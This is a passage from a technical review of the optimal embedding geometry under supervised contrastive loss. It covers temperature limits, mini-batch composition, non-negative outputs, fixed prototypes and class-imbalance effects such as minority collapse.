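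They prove this for cross-entropy with features tied to the weights, but the same steps work for SupCon. The part that selects regular simplices holds for any positive constant c. The rest concerns the limits of low and high temperature, where replacing exp(1/τ) with a fixed fraction of it changes only the thresholds. For instance, with M = 2, the preference in the six-class example flips at about τ = 0.53.

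The restriction to softmax codes is a serious one at low temperature. The minimizer at a positive temperature need not be a softmax code, only close to one. In the six-class example, consider this arrangement in four dimensions:

1. Put four points at the corners of a square centred on the origin.
2. Tilt all four by 7 degrees in the same direction along the third axis.
3. Put the last two points 50 degrees on either side of the opposite end of that axis, tilted into the fourth dimension, so that they are 100 degrees apart.

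Neighbouring corners of the square are now 89.1 degrees apart, slightly too close for a softmax code. But there are only four such pairs, and the eight pairs made of one corner and one of the last two points are 94.5 degrees apart. At τ = 0.05 the cross-entropy is 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ for the tetrahedron and opposite pair, so the best softmax code is not the overall optimum at that temperature. At τ = 0.1 a tilted square with slightly different angles has about the same cross-entropy as the tetrahedron and opposite pair.

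This doesn't contradict the limit that Jiang and colleagues derived. As τ shrinks, the best tilt shrinks to zero and the arrangement approaches a softmax code, namely a square plus two points in the plane at right angles to it. That code has a higher loss than the tetrahedron and pair because 12 of its pairs are at right angles, but a small tilt removes eight of these right angles and otherwise barely raises the loss.

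When K = 2d, this freedom disappears because the cross-polytope is the only code. In *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*, Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) study this case at τ = 1 for a self-supervised loss, in which every example is its own class. They prove that the cross-polytope is optimal among arrangements where the two views of each example coincide and every point has another point opposite it. They conjecture that the best arrangement always has these two properties, and leave all other cases with K above d + 1 open. When the views coincide, their loss is the reduced formula with c = exp(1/τ).

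Results on energy minimization support the conjecture without proving it. *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021) collects theorems about universally optimal arrangements, which minimize the total energy of all pairs for every repulsive force in a certain family. The family includes exp(cos/τ) for every τ. The regular simplex and the cross-polytope are universally optimal, but no arrangement with a number of points strictly between theirs is. This is consistent with the best arrangement of six points in four dimensions changing with temperature.

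The theorems do not apply directly to SupCon, because it takes the logarithm of each class's sum before adding the classes together. The logarithm is concave, so a lower bound on the total energy gives no lower bound on the sum of logarithms. At low temperature, each sum is tiny compared with c, so the logarithm is almost linear and the loss is almost exactly the total energy.

### High temperature: balance, then spread in every direction

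At high temperature, we can expand the reduced loss in powers of 1/τ. For one class, think of a weighted list of numbers containing the value 1 with weight (M − 1)/M and the K − 1 cosines with the other class points, each with weight 1. Let m be the weighted mean of the list and v its variance. Then

log[c + Σ exp(cosine/τ)] − 1/τ ≈ log(K − 1/M) − (1 − m)/τ + v/(2τ²)

The largest term that depends on the arrangement is m/τ. Its average over classes depends only on the sum of all the cosines, which equals the squared length of the sum of the class points, minus K. The average is therefore smallest when the class points sum to zero. This does not require a simplex, and it is possible for any K of at least 2 in two or more dimensions.

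When the class points sum to zero, each point's cosines with the others add up to −1, because its cosine with itself is 1. The mean m is then the same for every class and every such arrangement. Only the variance term differs between these arrangements, and it is lowest when the sum of squared cosines is lowest.

The matrix of cosines gives a lower bound for that sum. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to K, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues are each K/d. This minimum is K²/d, which includes K from the diagonal. Points that reach it are spread equally in every direction, so their average squared coordinate along any axis through the centre is 1/d.

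For six classes in four dimensions, the bound is 9. The two triangles reach it, because the six diagonal entries of 1 and the twelve entries of 1/4 add up to 9. The tetrahedron and opposite pair total 9.33.

In this case the two triangles are the only arrangement that meets both conditions. The matrix of cosines must multiply every vector in a four-dimensional subspace of six-dimensional space by 3/2 and send the two remaining directions to zero. One of those two directions is the all-ones vector, because the points sum to zero. Because the matrix has ones on its diagonal, the entries of the other direction must all have the same absolute value. They must also sum to zero, so three are positive and three negative. That gives cosines of −1/2 within each group of three and 0 between the groups. The SupCon optimum over all arrangements, not only softmax codes, therefore approaches the two triangles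 as the temperature rises.

The same reasoning shows that five points in three dimensions cannot reach the bound, since five entries of equal size cannot add up to zero. Six points in a plane can reach it in many ways, because any two equilateral triangles satisfy both conditions, whatever the angle between them. Among these arrangements, the regular hexagon has the lowest next term in the expansion.

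### Many classes: an even cover of the sphere

Lu and Steinerberger proved for cross-entropy that the optimal points become uniformly distributed over the sphere as the number of classes K grows and the dimension stays fixed, according to Alcala and colleagues' summary. The reduced formula suggests the same for SupCon. The sum over the other classes grows with K but the constant c doesn't, so the two losses become nearly the same for very large K.

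According to Vock and colleagues, Wang and Isola described self-supervised contrastive learning in 2020 as a trade-off between alignment, which pulls positives together, and uniformity, which spreads the embeddings evenly over the sphere. In the supervised case with many classes, alignment corresponds to class collapse and uniformity to an even spread of class points.

How many classes count as "very large" depends on the temperature. The constant c is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and 22,000 at τ = 0.1, so c is still far from negligible for a thousand classes in 128 dimensions at τ = 0.1.

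With 1,000 classes in 128 dimensions and τ = 0.1, almost any well-spread arrangement does nearly as well as the simplex, which does not fit. When classes are large, the simplex would have a loss of 0.044 above the fixed term log(M − 1), compared with about 0.065 for points placed at random on the sphere and 6.9 for a network that mapped every image to one point. The best arrangement lies between the simplex and the random points. The gap between those two is small because the K²/d bound allows the typical size of a cosine among 1,000 points that sum to zero to be as low as 0.083, less than 5 degrees from a right angle.

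### What happens as the dimension varies

With ten classes, reducing the dimension raises the loss only slightly until very few dimensions remain. The table shows how far the loss exceeds log(M − 1) for large classes, as in the earlier comparison with the orthogonal frame. The arrangement in eight dimensions is good but not necessarily the best at τ = 0.1.

| Dimensions | Arrangement | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
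| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Regular simplex | 0.00013 | 0.681 |
| 8 | Two five-point simplices at right angles | 0.00024 | 0.696 |
| 5 | Cross-polytope | 0.00036 | 0.742 |
| 2 | Regular ten-sided polygon | 0.261 | 1.127 |

Reducing the dimension from nine to five raises the loss by 0.06 at τ = 0.5 and by 0.0002 at τ = 0.1. In two dimensions, neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart and the loss is much higher.

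Jiang and colleagues ran a similar sweep with 50-layer networks on ImageNet, again with cross-entropy. Accuracy fell slowly as they reduced the feature dimension, closely tracking the largest achievable distance between a class weight and the hull of the others. They also proved upper and lower bounds on that distance. For 1,000 classes, the lower bound is 0.44 in 128 dimensions and 0.10 in ten. They conclude that the dimension needed for a given separation grows only logarithmically with the number of classes, which would explain why 512 features are enough for face-recognition systems. But the bounds are loose. In 128 dimensions the upper bound is about 1.9, although the true distance cannot exceed 1 when K is greater than d + 1.

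Vock and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits with different embedding dimensions and measured how closely the embeddings matched a regular simplex with ten corners. Both of their measures improved up to nine dimensions, the fewest that can hold this simplex. One of them, Procrustes similarity, reached about 0.9. It is computed after rotating and shifting the embeddings to fit the simplex as well as possible, and it equals 1 for a perfect match.

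This experiment used a different loss from SupCon. As in Soft SupCon, the loss gave pairs of different digits a weight of 1/e instead of 0. It also compared embeddings by squared Euclidean distance, so they did not have to lie on a sphere. At the minimum of this loss, all pairs of classes are at distance 1.

Part of the improvement also follows from how Procrustes similarity works. The ten corners of a simplex vary equally in nine directions, so embeddings in d dimensions can match at most d/9 of that variation. Even a perfect network would score no more than 0.56 in five dimensions. The sweep shows that the embeddings get close to the predicted simplex when they have enough dimensions, but not what shape they take with fewer. In a variant where the target also encoded the thickness and slant of the digits, the ideal shape needed 11 dimensions, and the fit improved up to 11.

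*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* reports training a convolutional network with two-dimensional features on MNIST, once on three digits and once on all ten. Only the three-class simplex fits in the plane, but the learned features approached equally spaced directions in both cases. Jiang and colleagues caution that this work relies on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, instead of fixing vector lengths to 1. In their own tests, weight decay did not give equal lengths or equal spacing when there were relatively many classes.

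### Which class goes where

When there are too few dimensions for a simplex, it can also matter which classes sit next to each other. In a simplex, all pairs of class points are equally far apart, so swapping two classes changes nothing. In a square, each class has two near neighbours and one distant opposite, so swapping two classes can change which ones are neighbours.

Jiang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with two-dimensional features on four CIFAR-10 classes: automobile, cat, dog and truck. Up to rotation and reflection, these classes can occupy the corners of a square in three ways. In all five training runs, cat and dog ended up at neighbouring corners. When they instead fixed the classifier in each of the three arrangements, test accuracy was 89.95% with cat and dog at opposite corners, and 91.90% and 92.13% with the other two.

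All three assignments have the same loss in the free-embedding model, and also under SupCon with balanced classes. The preference for keeping cats near dogs must therefore come from the network and the images, as with the grouping of subclasses in the previous section.

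## How does the make-up of batches change the optimum?

Each training step compares only the points in one batch of a few hundred or a few thousand images. Even when the classes in the dataset are the same size, those in a random batch usually aren't, and the loss on an uneven batch is lowest at some arrangement other than the regular simplex.

### One batch at a time

Graf and colleagues illustrate this with batches of nine points from three classes, where the best arrangement depends on how many points come from each class. The table shows four such batches at τ = 1, with each loss summed over the nine anchors, as in their definition.

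| Cats, dogs, horses | Best arrangement for this batch | Lowest loss | Loss at the equilateral triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3, 3 | Equilateral triangle | 10.85 | 10.85 |
| 5, 2, 2 | Dogs and horses each 129° from the cats and 102° from each other | 11.61 | 11.70 |
| 5, 4, 0 | Cats and dogs opposite each other | 12.77 | 13.60 |
| 7, 1, 1 | Dog and horse at the same point, opposite the cats | 12.85 | 13.04 |

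Each class still collapses in all four batches, and only the angles between classes change. With five cats, two dogs and two horses, there are ten cat–dog pairs and ten cat–horse pairs but only four dog–horse pairs, so moving the dogs and horses away from the cats lowers the loss more than keeping them away from each other. With seven cats, the lone dog and the lone horse have no positives, so they contribute no loss terms of their own and nothing pushes them apart.

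Graf and colleagues' numerical check used three classes of four points and all 167,960 possible batches of nine, allowing repeats. Only 8,000 of these batches contain three points from each class, so the equilateral triangle is the best arrangement for about 5% of them. Even so, 100,000 steps of gradient descent brought the average loss almost exactly to the theorem's value for the triangle. Individual batches still had very different losses at the triangle, with 10.85 for a balanced batch and 18.71 for a batch drawn entirely from one class.

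### Why all the batches together restore the simplex

Graf and colleagues prove their theorem by counting how often each pair of points appears in the same batch. An averaging argument like the one Vock and colleagues use for the full training set is shorter. The loss of any batch is a convex function of the matrix of cosines, so the sum over all batches is convex too. The sum also has a symmetry that most single batches lack, because renaming the classes or swapping two points of the same class only reorders the list of all possible batches.

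As before, averaging an optimal matrix over all these renamings gives one that is at least as good, with just one cosine a within classes and one cosine c between them. In a batch of b points, an anchor whose class has l points then has a loss of

log[(l − 1) + (b − l)·exp((c − a)/τ)]

This falls as the gap a − c widens, whatever l is. The squared-length inequality limits the gap to at most K/(K − 1), and only the collapsed simplex reaches that limit. After the averaging, the uneven batches therefore all have the same optimum. The argument requires classes of equal size, because otherwise renaming them would change the list of batches.

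It also covers a case that the theorem of Graf and colleagues leaves out, in which both views of a photograph always enter the batch together. The averaged matrix then has a third value, for two views of the same photograph. By Jensen's inequality, each anchor's loss is still at least the expression above, where a is now the anchor's average cosine with its positives in the batch. The collapsed simplex maximizes a and minimizes c, so it remains the optimum for balanced classes.

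*Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (2024) points out that the gradient on one random batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss over all batches. Training on random batches therefore optimizes this expected loss, which the paper shows depends on the batch size for three common self-supervised losses. Cho and colleagues similarly prove that, for their self-supervised loss, the average over all batches of a given size is not a constant multiple of the full-batch loss, but the two have the same minimizers if the embedding dimension is large enough for the simplex.

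The gradient at the simplex is zero only when averaged over batches, though. A batch with five cats, two dogs and two horses still pushes the points away from the triangle, and other batches push them back. The size of this effect depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.1, moving the points away from the triangle could lower the loss of any batch in the table by at most about 0.00001. At the temperatures people use, uneven counts are therefore a minor problem for a handful of classes, and which examples appear together in a batch matters more.

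### Views are not a substitute for classmates

With two views per photograph, every anchor has at least one positive, the other view of the same photograph. If the batch contains no other photograph of its class, the other view is the only positive, so the anchor's loss term is exactly the self-supervised one and the batch does not pull the photograph toward others of its class.

When there are many classes, an anchor often has no classmates in its batch. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equal classes and a batch holds 256 images. Each of the other 255 images has a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to the anchor's class, so the chance of at least one classmate is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁵, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases, the label adds no positives. In a batch of 4,096, an anchor has about four classmates on average, and only about 2% of anchors have none.

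The batch size also changes how much of the pull on an anchor comes from the other view of the same photograph. An anchor with j other images of its class in the batch has 2j + 1 positives, all weighted equally. Averaged over random batches, the other view has about 85% of the weight with 256 images and 15% with 4,096. In the full training set it would have less than 0.1%.

This resembles the mixed loss that Lee, Oh and colleagues studied, in which extra weight on an anchor's own views keeps classes spread out, but the effect on the optimum is different. In the mixed loss, the anchor's classmates are always in the denominator, so they push it away even when their own positive weight is small. In a small batch, an absent classmate is missing from the denominator too. By the averaging argument, the collapsed simplex is still optimal over all paired-view batches, even if every batch contains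 only one photograph per class. In that case, only repulsion from the other classes brings a class together, as in the negatives-only loss of Luthra, Yang and Galanti.

That force may act slowly. Networks trained with the negatives-only loss and with SupCon still had quite different embeddings after 1,000 epochs. Two given images also rarely share a batch. With ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, they do so about once in 5,000 epochs with batches of 256, and about once in 310 epochs with batches of 4,096. So most images in a class have to come together indirectly, through other images and the network's shared weights.

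### When some batches never occur

The averaging argument relies on every batch being possible. For their self-supervised loss with batches of two examples, Cho and colleagues prove that the simplex stops being optimal if even one pair of examples never shares a batch. No term pushes that pair apart, so the two examples can move closer together, which lets all the other pairs move further apart.

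They checked this with eight examples, which make 28 possible batches of two. Gradient descent on all 28 batches together reached the regular simplex in 16 dimensions and the cross-polytope in four, as full-batch training did. Gradient descent on only some of the batches reached neither. After 500 steps, training on one random batch at a time had not reached the optimum, but methods that chose high-loss batches had nearly reached it. On real images, a method that groups hard-to-separate examples into the same batch raised retrieval accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 31.3% to 32.5%.

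A more drastic restriction is to divide the dataset into batches once and reuse the same division in every epoch. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, work out the optimum for a broad family of self-supervised losses. Suppose N examples fall into fixed batches of m each. At the optimum:

- the two views of each example coincide,
- the average cosine between different examples is −1/(N − 1), the same as with a full batch, and
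- the cosines are no longer all equal, and their variance lies between (N − m)/((m − 1)(N − 1)²) and N times that.

Each batch of m examples forms its own simplex, with cosines of −1/(m − 1) between its points, and the loss doesn't depend on how these simplices are rotated relative to one another. The points of each batch sum to zero, so the cosines between two batches always average zero. Their variance is lowest when the simplices are at right angles to one another and highest when they coincide. With four examples in two batches of two, each pair sits at opposite ends of a diameter. The two diameters can cross at right angles, forming a square, or coincide, so that examples from different batches land on the same point.

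The same thing happens to SupCon, where it can also mix up the classes. Suppose 18 points from three classes are split into two fixed batches, each with three cats, three dogs and three horses. Each batch reaches its lowest loss when its classes collapse to the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the two triangles can be turned independently without changing the total loss. The cats of one batch can therefore sit exactly where the dogs of the other do, and the simplex with all 18 points collapsed by class is only one of infinitely many optima.

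Lee, Lim and colleagues also measured the variance in 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100 with a self-supervised loss. It was 0.165 with batches of 32 and 0.140 with batches of 512. The drop with larger batches fits the theorem, but these runs drew random batches, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem's upper limits for 50,000 images are only about 0.032 and 0.002, so most of the measured variance must come from something else, probably from images that look alike. Adding a penalty that pulls every cosine between different examples towards −1/(N − 1) cut the variance to 0.101 and 0.092. The penalty also raised accuracy, more so at small batch sizes. Lee, Lim and colleagues caution that it may suppress variance that reflects real structure in the data.

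### Non-negative outputs remove the conflict

If the network ends in a ReLU, one arrangement of embeddings can minimize the loss on every batch at once. Many networks already end this way. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the embeddings have no negative coordinates. In *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) add this restriction to the free-embedding model and find the optimum for any collection of batches, provided that d is at least K and every class in a batch has at least two points in that batch.

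For a batch of b points, let l be the number of points of one class. The total loss is at least

Σ over batches and their classes of l·log[(l − 1) + (b − l)·exp(−1/τ)]

An arrangement reaches this bound if and only if, within every batch, points of the same class coincide and points of different classes are at right angles. The orthogonal frame, in which each class collapses to one of K perpendicular vectors, always meets this condition.

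The proof applies Jensen's inequality to each batch as before, but the last step is much simpler. Two vectors with no negative coordinates cannot have a negative cosine, so the lowest possible cosine between classes is 0. The best angle is therefore 90 degrees regardless of the number of classes or the number of points in each, whereas without the restriction to non-negative coordinates the lowest common cosine depends on how many classes the batch contains.

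Kini and colleagues give an example with three classes (cats, dogs and horses) and three batches, each containing two of the classes. Without the restriction, each batch's optimum puts its two classes in opposite directions, but three classes cannot all be opposite one another. The overall optimum is a triangle, which is not optimal for any single batch. With the restriction, each batch's optimum puts its two classes at right angles, so three perpendicular vectors are optimal for all three batches at once. No batch then pushes the points away from the optimum, whereas uneven batches do at the simplex.

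The theorem doesn't need classes of equal size either, in a single batch or in the dataset. The perpendicular arrangement has a slightly higher loss than the simplex, but the difference is tiny at low temperature, as shown earlier. Subtracting the average of the K perpendicular vectors from each of them gives a regular simplex, up to scale.

Kini and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits, using the whole set as one batch. The loss converged to the minimum the theorem predicts, both for classes of equal size and for classes of unequal size. With equal classes, adding a ReLU after the projection network had no clear effect on accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 was 72.3% with the ReLU and 72.2% without it.

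### Which examples must share a batch

The orthogonal frame is always an optimum under this restriction, but it may not be the only one, because the conditions apply only to points that share a batch. Suppose one batch contains half the cats and all the dogs, and another contains the other half of the cats and all the horses. The embeddings of the two groups of cats can then be orthogonal, and the dogs can have the same embedding as the horses, without raising the loss.

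Kini and colleagues state exactly when this cannot happen. Draw a graph with one node per training example and connect two examples if they ever appear in the same batch. The orthogonal frame is the unique optimum, apart from rotations, if and only if:

1. within every class, a chain of connected classmates links any two examples, and
2. for every pair of classes, at least one example of one class is connected to at least one example of the other.

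The conditions are sufficient because, at the optimum, two examples in the same batch have equal embeddings if they share a class and perpendicular embeddings if they don't. If cat 1 shares a batch with cat 2, and cat 2 shares another with cat 3, all three have the same embedding, although cats 1 and 3 never share a batch. Once every class is a single point, one batch containing a cat and a dog makes all cats perpendicular to all dogs. The conditions are also necessary. If a class splits into two groups that no batch connects, the groups can take perpendicular directions (which requires K + 1 dimensions), and if two classes never share a batch, they can have the same embedding.

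A fixed division into batches fails this test unless there is only one batch. Each example belongs to only one batch, so the first condition requires each class to fit inside one batch, and the second then requires all classes to be in the same batch.

Reshuffling the examples every epoch helps because it puts different examples in the same batch over time. Kini and colleagues describe it as a random approximation to the sum over all possible orderings of the dataset, where every pair of examples shares a batch in some ordering. They call the argument rough because no training run comes close to using all the orderings.

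Their remedy, batch-binding, adds the same K examples, one from each class, to every batch. Every cat then shares a batch with the chosen cat, and the chosen examples all appear together, so both conditions hold even if the division into batches never changes. With ten classes, this adds ten examples to each batch of 128.

They compared three schemes by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and tracking how far the class averages were from an orthogonal frame:

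- With a fixed division into batches, the class averages did not converge to the orthogonal frame, and the result was worst when class sizes were very unequal.
- With reshuffling in every epoch, they came much closer, but in some epochs they moved far away again.
- With a fixed division plus batch-binding, they converged quickly and steadily.

A network shares its weights across all batches, which might have lined up the batches even though the loss doesn't require it, but the first result shows that the shared weights were not enough in these runs.

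Binding also helped in harder settings, including a network with only 200,000 weights and CIFAR-100, where some classes had only five to ten images and a random batch could miss them entirely. It did not clearly improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with class sizes decreasing gradually until the smallest was 100 times smaller than the largest, accuracy was 68.1% with binding and 67.8% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

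Binding also brought a network without a final ReLU closer to the regular simplex on balanced CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't explain this result. When outputs can be negative, uneven batches have different best angles, so linking them through shared examples produces a compromise that need not be the simplex.

### Fixed reference points in every batch

Binding examples are ordinary images whose embeddings move during training. They lead all batches to the same arrangement but do not determine which one. Gill, Vakilian and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Engineering the Neural Collapse Geometry of Supervised-Contrastive Loss*, choose one unit vector per class in advance, called a prototype, keep it fixed during training, and put several copies of every prototype into each batch. An anchor then has its class's prototype among its positives and all the other prototypes among its negatives.

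The copies add almost no computation. Each embedding needs only K extra dot products, because its dot product with every copy of a prototype is the same, and the number of copies multiplies the corresponding terms.

When the copies greatly outnumber the images in the batch, the terms that compare images with one another become negligible. Write w_c for the prototype of class c, and let the anchor have embedding h and class y. Apart from constants, the loss for that image becomes

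log Σ over classes c of exp(w_c·h/τ) − 2·(w_y·h)/τ

If the 2 were a 1, this would be the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with the prototypes as fixed weights. The extra pull towards the image's own prototype comes from the terms in which the prototype is the anchor. The other images in the batch no longer appear, so the make-up of the batch does not affect the optimum.

Gill and colleagues prove that if the prototypes form a regular simplex, the best embedding for each image is its own prototype. Jensen's inequality shows why. The prototypes of a simplex sum to zero, so the K − 1 prototypes of other classes average −w_y/(K − 1). The cross-entropy part of the loss is therefore at least

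log[1 + (K − 1)·exp(−K·(w_y·h)/((K − 1)τ))]

This bound is lowest when w_y·h is 1, and there it holds with equality. The additional pull is strongest at the same place.

Far fewer copies were enough in practice. Gill and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.1 with batches of 2,048, after cutting five of the ten classes to a tenth or a hundredth of their size. Without prototypes, the class averages did not converge to a simplex. Adding ten copies of each class's prototype to the batch, 100 points in all, brought them much closer. With 50 copies per class, which made up about a fifth of the enlarged batch, they matched it almost exactly.

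The prototypes do not have to form a simplex. Gill and colleagues also used the limiting form of the loss to train networks with prototypes set at wider angles for the small classes, and with one prototype shared by all five large classes, half of the total. In each case the embeddings took on the chosen shape. They left open which shape, if any, would improve accuracy on new images.

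## What happens when classes have different sizes?

Most real collections of images have a few common classes and many rare ones. ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet built to study this imbalance, has between 5 and 1,280 images per class. On such data SupCon still collapses each class to a point, but the points no longer form a regular simplex. If one class is large enough, several small classes can collapse to the same point.

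### Where the balanced proof fails

Suppose class y has M_y of the N points. The proof for balanced classes fails at the step that averages over anchors, because the function log(a + b·eˣ) now differs between classes, with a = M_y − 1 and b = N − M_y. The average also gives more weight to large classes, since a class with 1,000 points supplies a hundred times as many anchors as a class with 10.

Suppose every class has collapsed, with class y at the point μ_y. The loss is then

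L = Σ over classes y of (M_y/N)·log[(M_y − 1) + Σ over k ≠ y of M_k·exp((μ_y·μ_k − 1)/τ)]

At low temperature the inner sum is small compared with M_y, and the logarithm is nearly linear. For large classes, the division by M_y that this produces cancels the weight M_y in front. The anchors of class y then contribute a term proportional to M_k for each other class k, and the anchors of class k contribute one proportional to M_y. Apart from a constant,

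L ≈ Σ over pairs of classes of ((M_y + M_k)/N)·exp((μ_y·μ_k − 1)/τ)

Two classes repel each other in proportion to their combined size. Two small classes therefore repel each other least, and at the optimum they are closer together, which leaves more room for the large ones.

### Collapse survives, equal angles do not

The uniqueness theorem of Vock and colleagues covers classes of different sizes, so the optimum is still collapsed and unique when K is at most d. The theorem also states that the cosine between two classes depends only on their sizes, because swapping two classes of equal size cannot change the unique optimal matrix of cosines.

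That last statement holds only within one dataset, because the angle between two classes also depends on the sizes of the other classes. At τ = 1, two classes of 150 images each are 120 degrees apart if the third class also has 150 images, and about 35 degrees apart if it has 2,700.

The theorem doesn't give the angles or prove that small classes sit closer together. Vock and colleagues' evidence for that comes from simulations of ten classes at τ = 0.1. As the class sizes moved from equal to proportions of 1:2:…:10, the cosines between classes became uneven, with the smallest classes closest to one another. The approximate loss above predicts the same pattern. When all ten classes are large and in these proportions, it puts the two smallest about 91 degrees apart and the two largest about 98 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in the simplex.

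In the same simulations, Soft SupCon kept all classes equally far apart. Its weights don't depend on class size. At temperatures up to τ*, where the classes form a regular simplex, a single arrangement minimizes every anchor's loss, so the number of anchors in each class doesn't affect the best arrangement.

Above τ*, no arrangement minimizes every anchor's loss at once, so the best arrangement is a trade-off between anchors and again depends on class sizes. In plain SupCon, this trade-off exists at every temperature.

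### Computing the angles

Nguyen and colleagues show how to compute the best angles, since no simple formula gives them in general. They solve for the K by K matrix of cosines between classes. It must have ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, which guarantees that unit vectors with those cosines exist. The matrices that meet these conditions form a convex set, and the loss is strictly convex on it, so standard software can find the single best matrix. Factoring that matrix gives the class points.

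They also prove that K − 1 dimensions are always enough. If the smallest eigenvalue of the best matrix were positive, one could subtract a small amount from every off-diagonal entry without making any eigenvalue negative. This would move all the classes further apart and lower the loss, which is impossible at the optimum. So the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the points fit into K − 1 dimensions.

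Nguyen and colleagues' loss compares one positive with k randomly drawn negatives. The negatives come only from other classes in one version and from the whole dataset in the other. The researchers tested the method by training a 50-layer network with two-dimensional embeddings on 1,500, 750 and 750 images from three CIFAR-10 classes.

| Negatives | Cosine, large and small class (computed) | Same (network) | Cosine, two small classes (computed) | Same (network) |
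| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other classes only | −0.689 | −0.688, −0.691 | −0.048 | −0.049 |
| Whole dataset | −0.628 | −0.630, −0.627 | −0.211 | −0.210 |

The match is very close. The small classes are about 93 degrees apart in the first version and 102 degrees apart in the second, instead of 120. (The paper's discussion has the two versions the other way round, but its formulas agree with the order here.)

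### When small classes merge

Now take one large class with a share λ of the data and K − 1 equally small ones. By symmetry, all the small classes have the same cosine a with the large class and the same cosine b with one another. The zero eigenvalue ties the two together:

b = ((K − 1)a² − 1)/(K − 2)

At a = −1 this gives b = 1, so all the small classes sit at a single point opposite the large one. Researchers call this minority collapse. Raising a above −1 separates the small classes from one another, which lowers the loss, but also brings them closer to the large class, which raises it. The second effect occurs at least λ/(1 − λ) times as often in the random draws. If λ is large enough, the second effect always outweighs the first and the small classes stay merged.

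According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier work on contrastive learning had proved this only in the limit where the small classes' shares vanish. They give an explicit threshold. When negatives come from the whole dataset, the small classes merge if

λ ≥ (1 − √(1 − β²))/β, with β = 1/(1 + 1/(4γ(1 + 3e²))) and γ = 2(K − 1)/(K − 2)

For three classes, γ = 4 and β = 0.9973, so the threshold is 92.9%. For ten classes, γ = 2.25 and β = 0.9952, so the threshold is 90.7%. A dataset with one class of 5,000 images and nine classes of 57 images each would just meet the ten-class threshold. When negatives come only from other classes, a share of 94.4% is enough for any number of classes.

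These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a second experiment with 2,700, 150 and 150 images, the two small classes still merged almost exactly, although the large class had only 90% of the images. Minimizing the loss directly for three classes and many negatives shows that the small classes merge when the large class has about 90% of the images if negatives come from the whole dataset, but only about 75% if they come from other classes.

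The loss in this theorem has no temperature, which amounts to τ = 1, but temperature has a large effect here. The relation between a and b also holds for SupCon, so one can minimize the SupCon loss over a alone. The table shows the angle between the two small classes, for three classes with many points each.

| Share of the large class | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 120° | 120° | 120° |
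| 50% | 118° | 113° | 105° |
| 90% | 111° | 80° | 35° |
| 99% | 101° | 13° | 0° |

For SupCon with large classes, the small classes merge completely once the dominant class's share of the data exceeds 92.4% at τ = 1 or 99.1% at τ = 0.5. These exact thresholds come from checking whether the loss rises as a moves up from −1, and they don't depend on the number of small classes. At low temperature, the small classes merge only if together they hold less than about e^(−2/τ)/2 of the data, which is one part in a billion at τ = 0.1. Exact merging is therefore not a practical concern for the SupCon optimum at τ = 0.1, although small classes do move closer together.

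### Rebalancing the loss

The obvious remedy is to remove the effect of class size from the loss. Balanced contrastive learning (BCL), proposed by Zhu and colleagues in 2022, replaces each class's sum in the denominator with an average, so that every class pushes on an anchor equally. Jeong and colleagues prove that the minimum of this loss is not the regular simplex for three or more classes of unequal size, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' argument that it is the regular simplex for any class sizes.

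BCL balances each anchor's loss but still adds up the losses of all anchors, so class y has weight M_y/N in the total. At the simplex, the push between classes y and k is then proportional to M_y + M_k. A regular simplex can be a minimum only if each class is pushed equally by all the others. With three or more classes of unequal sizes, neither BCL nor plain SupCon meets this condition.

BCL's push has the same form as SupCon's at low temperature. So when classes are large and τ is small, balancing the denominator barely changes the optimal angles.

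Jeong and colleagues add a step they call structural balancing, which averages the anchors' losses within each class and then across classes, so each class has weight 1/K. They call the result fully balanced contrastive learning (FBCL). Once the classes collapse, each contributes the same function, log(1 + Σ exp((μ_y·μ_k − 1)/τ)), and the proof for balanced classes applies again. They prove at τ = 1 that the collapsed simplex is the only minimum, and the argument does not depend on that value of τ.

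Structural balancing also changes how strongly the loss contracts each class. In SupCon and BCL, the part of the loss that pulls positives together weights the variance within class y by about M_y/N, whereas in FBCL the weight is about 1/K for every class.

The losses were tested on ImageNet-LT with a 50-layer network. Training combined the contrastive loss with a classifier's cross-entropy loss, which was adjusted for class frequency.

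| Contrastive loss | All classes | Over 100 images | Under 20 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-supervised | 55.2% | 65.0% | 36.2% |
| SupCon | 55.8% | 65.8% | 36.1% |
| BCL | 56.0% | 65.8% | 36.2% |
| FBCL | 56.6% | 66.4% | 37.5% |

FBCL's gain of 0.6 points over BCL is larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.1 points for both. Rare classes gained the most. But even the loss that doesn't use labels came within 1.4 points of FBCL, so the choice of contrastive loss matters little when a classifier trains alongside it.

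On iNaturalist, a dataset of 437,500 images in 8,142 classes, structural balancing raised BCL's accuracy from 71.3% to 72.2%. Adding it to two stronger methods raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points on both datasets. The FBCL networks trained on ImageNet-LT also did slightly better than the BCL networks on 11 other image datasets, with a mean accuracy of 69.1% compared with 68.7% when only a linear classifier was retrained.

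It is unclear how much of this comes from the simplex. The embeddings had 1,024 dimensions, enough for the simplex on ImageNet-LT but far too few for iNaturalist, where the method helped anyway. In a small demonstration with three ImageNet classes in proportions of 1000:10:1, only FBCL produced a regular simplex.

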